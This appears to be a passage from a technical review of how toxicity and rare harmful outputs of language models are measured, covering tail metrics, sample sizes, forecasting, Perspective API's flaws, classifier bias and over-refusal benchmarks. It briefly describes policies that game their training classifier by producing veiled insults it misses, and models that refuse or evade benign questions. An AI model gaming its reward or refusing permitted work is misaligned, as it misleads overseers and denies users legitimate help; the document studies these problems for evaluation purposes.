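G has the worst average score but the lowest share of responses over the threshold. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest score among several responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. E scores much worse than F on this measure, although both are abusive equally often. F scores worse than E on the worst prompts.

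Expected maximum toxicity also rises with the number of samples per prompt. E would score 0.12 with four samples instead of 25, so studies that draw different numbers of samples aren't comparable. CVaR depends on whether testers pool responses across prompts. The table's values are calculated from all the responses pooled together, but the training objective in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* takes the worst fraction for each prompt and then averages over prompts. Calculated that way at α = 0.05, E's CVaR is still 0.39 but F's is only 0.067, even though anyone who sends one of F's bad prompts receives abuse every time.

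Testers can also ask a language model to judge each response. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, uses a judge with separate labels for harmful text, gibberish and a failure to refuse. All three count as failures, so a model that produces gibberish can't pass as safe. But the prompts are all about safety or security risks, and no label covers needless refusal, so a model that politely refused everything would get a perfect score.

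Human ratings are the most direct measure, but they are expensive. In Duan's test of Distributional Dispreference Optimization, two annotators rated answers to 200 prompts. Even if a model gave no toxic answers to that many prompts, its true rate of toxic answers could be as high as 1.5%.

### How many samples a rare failure needs

That figure comes from a short calculation. If a model gives a toxic response with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence:

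$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Finding no toxic responses in 3,000 samples shows only that the toxicity rate is probably below 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, a service that gives a million responses a day would produce about 1,000 toxic ones daily. Comparing two methods takes even more samples, about 47,000 from each model for an 80% chance of telling a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%.

These numbers hold only if the samples are independent. A test with 30 responses to each of 100 prompts has 3,000 samples but only 100 different prompts. Model F, which has a toxic rate of 2%, would produce no toxic responses in that test 13% of the time.

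CVaR estimates are unreliable for the same reason. With 100 samples and α = 0.05, the estimate is an average of five answers. Policy A from the first section scores +1 on 99% of its answers and −10 on the remaining 1%, so its true CVaR at that level is −1.2. A test of 100 answers contains no toxic answer 37% of the time, and the estimate is then +1. It contains two about 18% of the time, which gives −3.4. Resampling the same 100 answers to get a confidence interval doesn't help if none of them is toxic.

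Safety benchmarks often draw very few samples per prompt. Broadwater imitated this practice by drawing three responses to each of about 90 prompts at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely next token, so the three responses should be nearly identical. When Broadwater sampled the same prompts many more times, partly at higher temperatures, models with similar scores on the small test had substantially different failure rates. Angell and colleagues similarly found that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied when judged by their most likely responses, but with 10,000 samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

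### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Testers can estimate a rare failure rate with fewer samples by drawing them from a model that fails more often and weighting its answers. Suppose the model under test gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 responses, and an unsafe version of it does so half the time. Each harmful answer from the unsafe version gets a weight of about 1/5,000, the ratio of the two probabilities. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful, and adding their weights and dividing by 500 gives about 1 in 10,000, the correct rate. With 500 samples from the model under test, testers would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

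This is importance sampling, the correction that RePULSe uses in training. Angell and colleagues found that it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling to produce matching estimates. It requires access to the model's weights, and it can underestimate the risk if the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of harmful answer that the original model gives.

They then used the method to test how much the wording of a request matters. A language model wrote 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, none intended to trick the model under test. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in eight million for a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 28% for the paraphrase "What is the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances?" Developers may therefore learn very little about the next user's request from a precise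 estimate for one wording.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the riskiest prompt in a large deployment from a small test. For each test prompt, they measure the probability $p$ that the model gives a particular harmful output, even if it never actually does so in the test. They convert this into a score,

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

and plot the highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. The points tend to fall close to a straight line, so they fit a line to the top ten and extend it.

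Suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least $10^{-6}$ of producing the harmful output, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least $10^{-4}$. A straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds. The next exponents, ignoring the minus sign, are about 2.7, 1.8 and 1.2. So one prompt in 10,000 should produce the harmful output at least 0.2% of the time, and one in a million at least 6.5%.

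Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Most of the experiments tracked one specific harmful sentence or keyword instead of harmful answers in general, because its probability is easy to compute.

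The method did worse on toxicity. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. This can happen when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks, or when the tail bends upwards instead of continuing in a straight line.

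This makes the forecasts a risky way to compare training objectives. An objective that removes common toxic answers but misses rare ones would lower the scores on most test prompts, and the line fitted to those scores could pass far below the remaining failures. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast accurate. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small test set and a large mock deployment, penalise the forecast's error, and discard any part of the update that would make a prompt riskier. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of this training reduced the forecast's squared error for a small Qwen model by a median factor of 3.3.

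OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) estimates failure rates by replaying past ChatGPT conversations in which the model awaiting release rewrites each final answer. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the predicted rates typically differed from the rates after release by a factor of 1.5, though the largest errors were about ten times as big. OpenAI also tried the method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection available to outside researchers. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still good enough for many comparisons.

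Deployment simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. OpenAI recommends adversarial testing for behaviour rarer than that.

### What a toxicity score means

All these methods need a way to decide whether a response is toxic. Much of the research described here used Perspective API. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. They dispute the common reading of its score as the probability that a text is toxic. Jigsaw normalised the scores on data in which half the comments were toxic, so they can be read as probabilities only for data with a similar proportion of toxic comments.

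If a classifier is calibrated on equal amounts of toxic and clean text, a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that a text from that mixture is toxic. But if only 1% of a model's responses are toxic, a response with the same score has about an 8% chance of being toxic, so most responses flagged at that score would be false alarms. The problem gets worse as detoxification succeeds, because toxic responses become rarer while the classifier keeps flagging clean ones by mistake.

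Jigsaw's Perspective API scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so an answer that turned abusive in its third paragraph could receive a low toxicity score. Jigsaw retrained the API's model without publishing version numbers. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. Hartmann and colleagues therefore warn against comparing results from different years.

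As of October 2026, Perspective API is still running but will close in December. It stopped accepting new usage requests in February, and Jigsaw isn't helping users move to another tool. After it closes, nobody will be able to exactly repeat the older experiments that used it. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets as a fixed baseline. For new work, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights.

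The available replacements also have problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data and therefore inherits its definition of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic regardless of tone or intent. Newer models such as Llama Guard take a written policy as part of their input, so testers can specify what they mean by harm, but studies that use different policies then measure harm by different definitions.

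### Training and testing on the same classifier

Training pushes the policy towards text that the classifier scores as clean, including toxic text that it misses. Suppose 90% of the reference model's responses are clean and score 0.05 for toxicity, 9% are crude abuse scoring 0.95, and 1% are veiled insults scoring 0.01. The reward is one minus the toxicity score. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy drops the crude abuse almost entirely, and veiled insults make up 1.6% of its responses. At β = 0.01, they make up 38%. The classifier would score this second policy as cleaner than the first, so testers who relied on it would wrongly conclude that training had removed the toxicity.

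A second classifier helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Faal and colleagues tested with a second classifier, Jigsaw's Perspective, but their own was trained on Jigsaw's comments, so the two probably make many of the same mistakes. The large fall in toxicity they report is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

The experiments in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* are a recent example of this problem. They include policies trained on RealToxicityPrompts with an earlier method that uses only the worst fraction α of responses, starting from Pythia-70M, a very small model. The table gives average toxicity in the worst 20% and the worst 80% of responses, as scored by the same classifier that supplied the reward.

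| Policy | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 0.460 | 0.400 |
| Trained at α = 0.9, close to a plain average | 0.292 | 0.094 |
| Trained at α = 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.086 |

Training on the worst tenth of responses (α = 0.1) reduced toxicity in the tail by almost two-thirds compared with training on nearly all of them (α = 0.9), and it didn't raise toxicity in the broader average. This is one of the clearest results in favour of a tail objective. As a check, the researchers used a separate language model to compare safety, but it didn't compare the α = 0.1 and α = 0.9 policies, so only the training classifier measured the difference between them. The reported variation between runs is also puzzling because, for the untrained model, it is the same to two decimal places on three tasks, although one of them uses a completely different scale.

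### Dialects and minority groups

Toxicity classifiers make systematic errors. In its own early tests, Jigsaw found that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because they named an identity. Hartmann and colleagues list later studies in which Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English, text about LGBTQIA+ people and reclaimed slurs. It also missed much of the implicit hatred aimed at minorities. Scores varied by language too. In a 2025 study, German text scored as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. In an earlier test, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

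A policy trained against such a classifier learns the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a harmless sentence scores 0.35 instead of 0.05 because it mentions a minority group. If the reward is one minus the score and β = 0.1, this error divides the optimal policy's odds of writing the sentence by 20. If developers use the logarithm of that reward, to make low rewards count for more, the error divides the odds by 44. An objective that trains only on the worst 5% of responses may be affected even more, because if a model is already mostly civil, many of the responses that the classifier puts in the worst 5% could be harmless sentences like this one.

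Faal and colleagues summarise two 2021 studies of how detoxification affects language models. Xu and colleagues found that it made models worse at handling the language of marginalised groups, and Welbl and colleagues found that it reduced models' coverage of those groups and their dialects. Stronger detoxification increased the bias. Both studies examined older techniques, such as filtering and steering the model as it writes. Faal and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training their reward model to recognise identity terms as well as toxicity, and they report lower toxicity on prompts about gender, race and religion. Avoiding these subjects would also lower the toxicity score, so the result doesn't establish that the model could still discuss these groups naturally.

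The damage can begin before reward training, because some developers use Perspective to remove toxic text from pretraining data. According to Hartmann and colleagues, this removes a disproportionate amount of minority speech, and a test with the same classifier can't detect the loss.

### Measuring what detoxification costs

Perplexity, the measure of fluency in the NEAT results, has a simple formula. For a text of $T$ tokens,

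$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Testers can measure another model's perplexity on the trained policy's own writing, but repetitive text may score well because repeated words are easy to predict. To guard against this, they can also measure diversity, for instance as the share of word pairs that are distinct. Faal's "cour cour cour cour" contains three identical word pairs, so its diversity score is one-third.

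The other option is to measure the trained policy's perplexity on text that people wrote. This shows whether the policy can still predict ordinary language, and testers can repeat the measurement for different dialects. If a policy's perplexity doubles on African-American English, which makes up 2% of the test text, and stays the same on standard English, its overall perplexity rises by only about 1.4%.

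Win rates measure helpfulness more directly, but they depend on how testers count ties and on whether the judge favours longer answers. They also average over prompts, so a policy that has become useless on a small set of sensitive subjects may still win half of its comparisons.

Over-refusal benchmarks measure that kind of loss. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). It also includes 200 unsafe prompts, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones. OR-Bench has about 80,000 safe prompts that sound harmful and a harder subset of about 1,000. Its larger size allows more precise comparisons between models. If a model refuses 13 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, its true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%.

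Simple tests search for phrases like "I can't help with that", so they miss responses that evade the question with general advice. Some of the policies trained on raw harmlessness rewards gave such responses. A judge has to check whether the response answered the question.

Few experiments compare how training objectives affect needless refusals while holding everything else fixed. OpenAI's controlled test of safe-completion training came close to this, and helpfulness on benign prompts rose slightly. In the Inada experiment, the version without the steeper penalty became evasive. With so few cases, it's hard to predict whether a particular objective will increase needless refusals.

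Developers publish safety results for new models in documents called system cards. Two successive models may differ in size, pretraining data, safety examples and reward all at once, so a lower rate of harmful answers or needless refusals in a system card rarely shows how much penalising bad answers more heavily contributed.

The misbehaviour rates in system cards may not match those in everyday use. OpenAI, for example, bases its rates on deliberately difficult prompts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, when a misbehaviour's frequency changed substantially between models, standard tests predicted the direction of the change only 54% of the time, compared with 92% for deployment simulation.

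### What a fair comparison needs

As with reward transformations, a test of any tail-focused objective should compare policies at equal KL, not equal β. Testers can plot toxicity in the tail against KL for each method. They can also compare policies with the same average reward to see how much the tail improves without a loss in ordinary performance. They should tune the baseline, which optimises the plain average reward, as carefully as the new method.

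The toxicity evaluator should have no part in training, and preferably should share no training data with the reward model. Human raters can check samples of both the responses it flags and the responses it passes. Only the second sample can reveal toxic text that the evaluator misses.

Testers need adversarial prompts to find harmful answers and harmless prompts to find needless refusals. Some of the harmless prompts should mention minority groups or use their dialects. Testers also need ordinary conversations, because neither set of prompts shows how often a problem would occur in normal use. It's best to report the results separately, since combining them would let good scores on one set hide bad scores on another.

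A single training run isn't enough to judge a method. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that models trained with different random seeds can behave differently once the data change, even if everything else about their training is the same. It proposes reporting how many runs the developers made, including discarded ones, and how many missed a stated standard. These two numbers give an upper bound on the chance that another run would fail. Most experiments on tail objectives have too few runs to show that this chance is low. If all five runs of a method meet the standard, the chance that the next one fails could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 runs without a failure.
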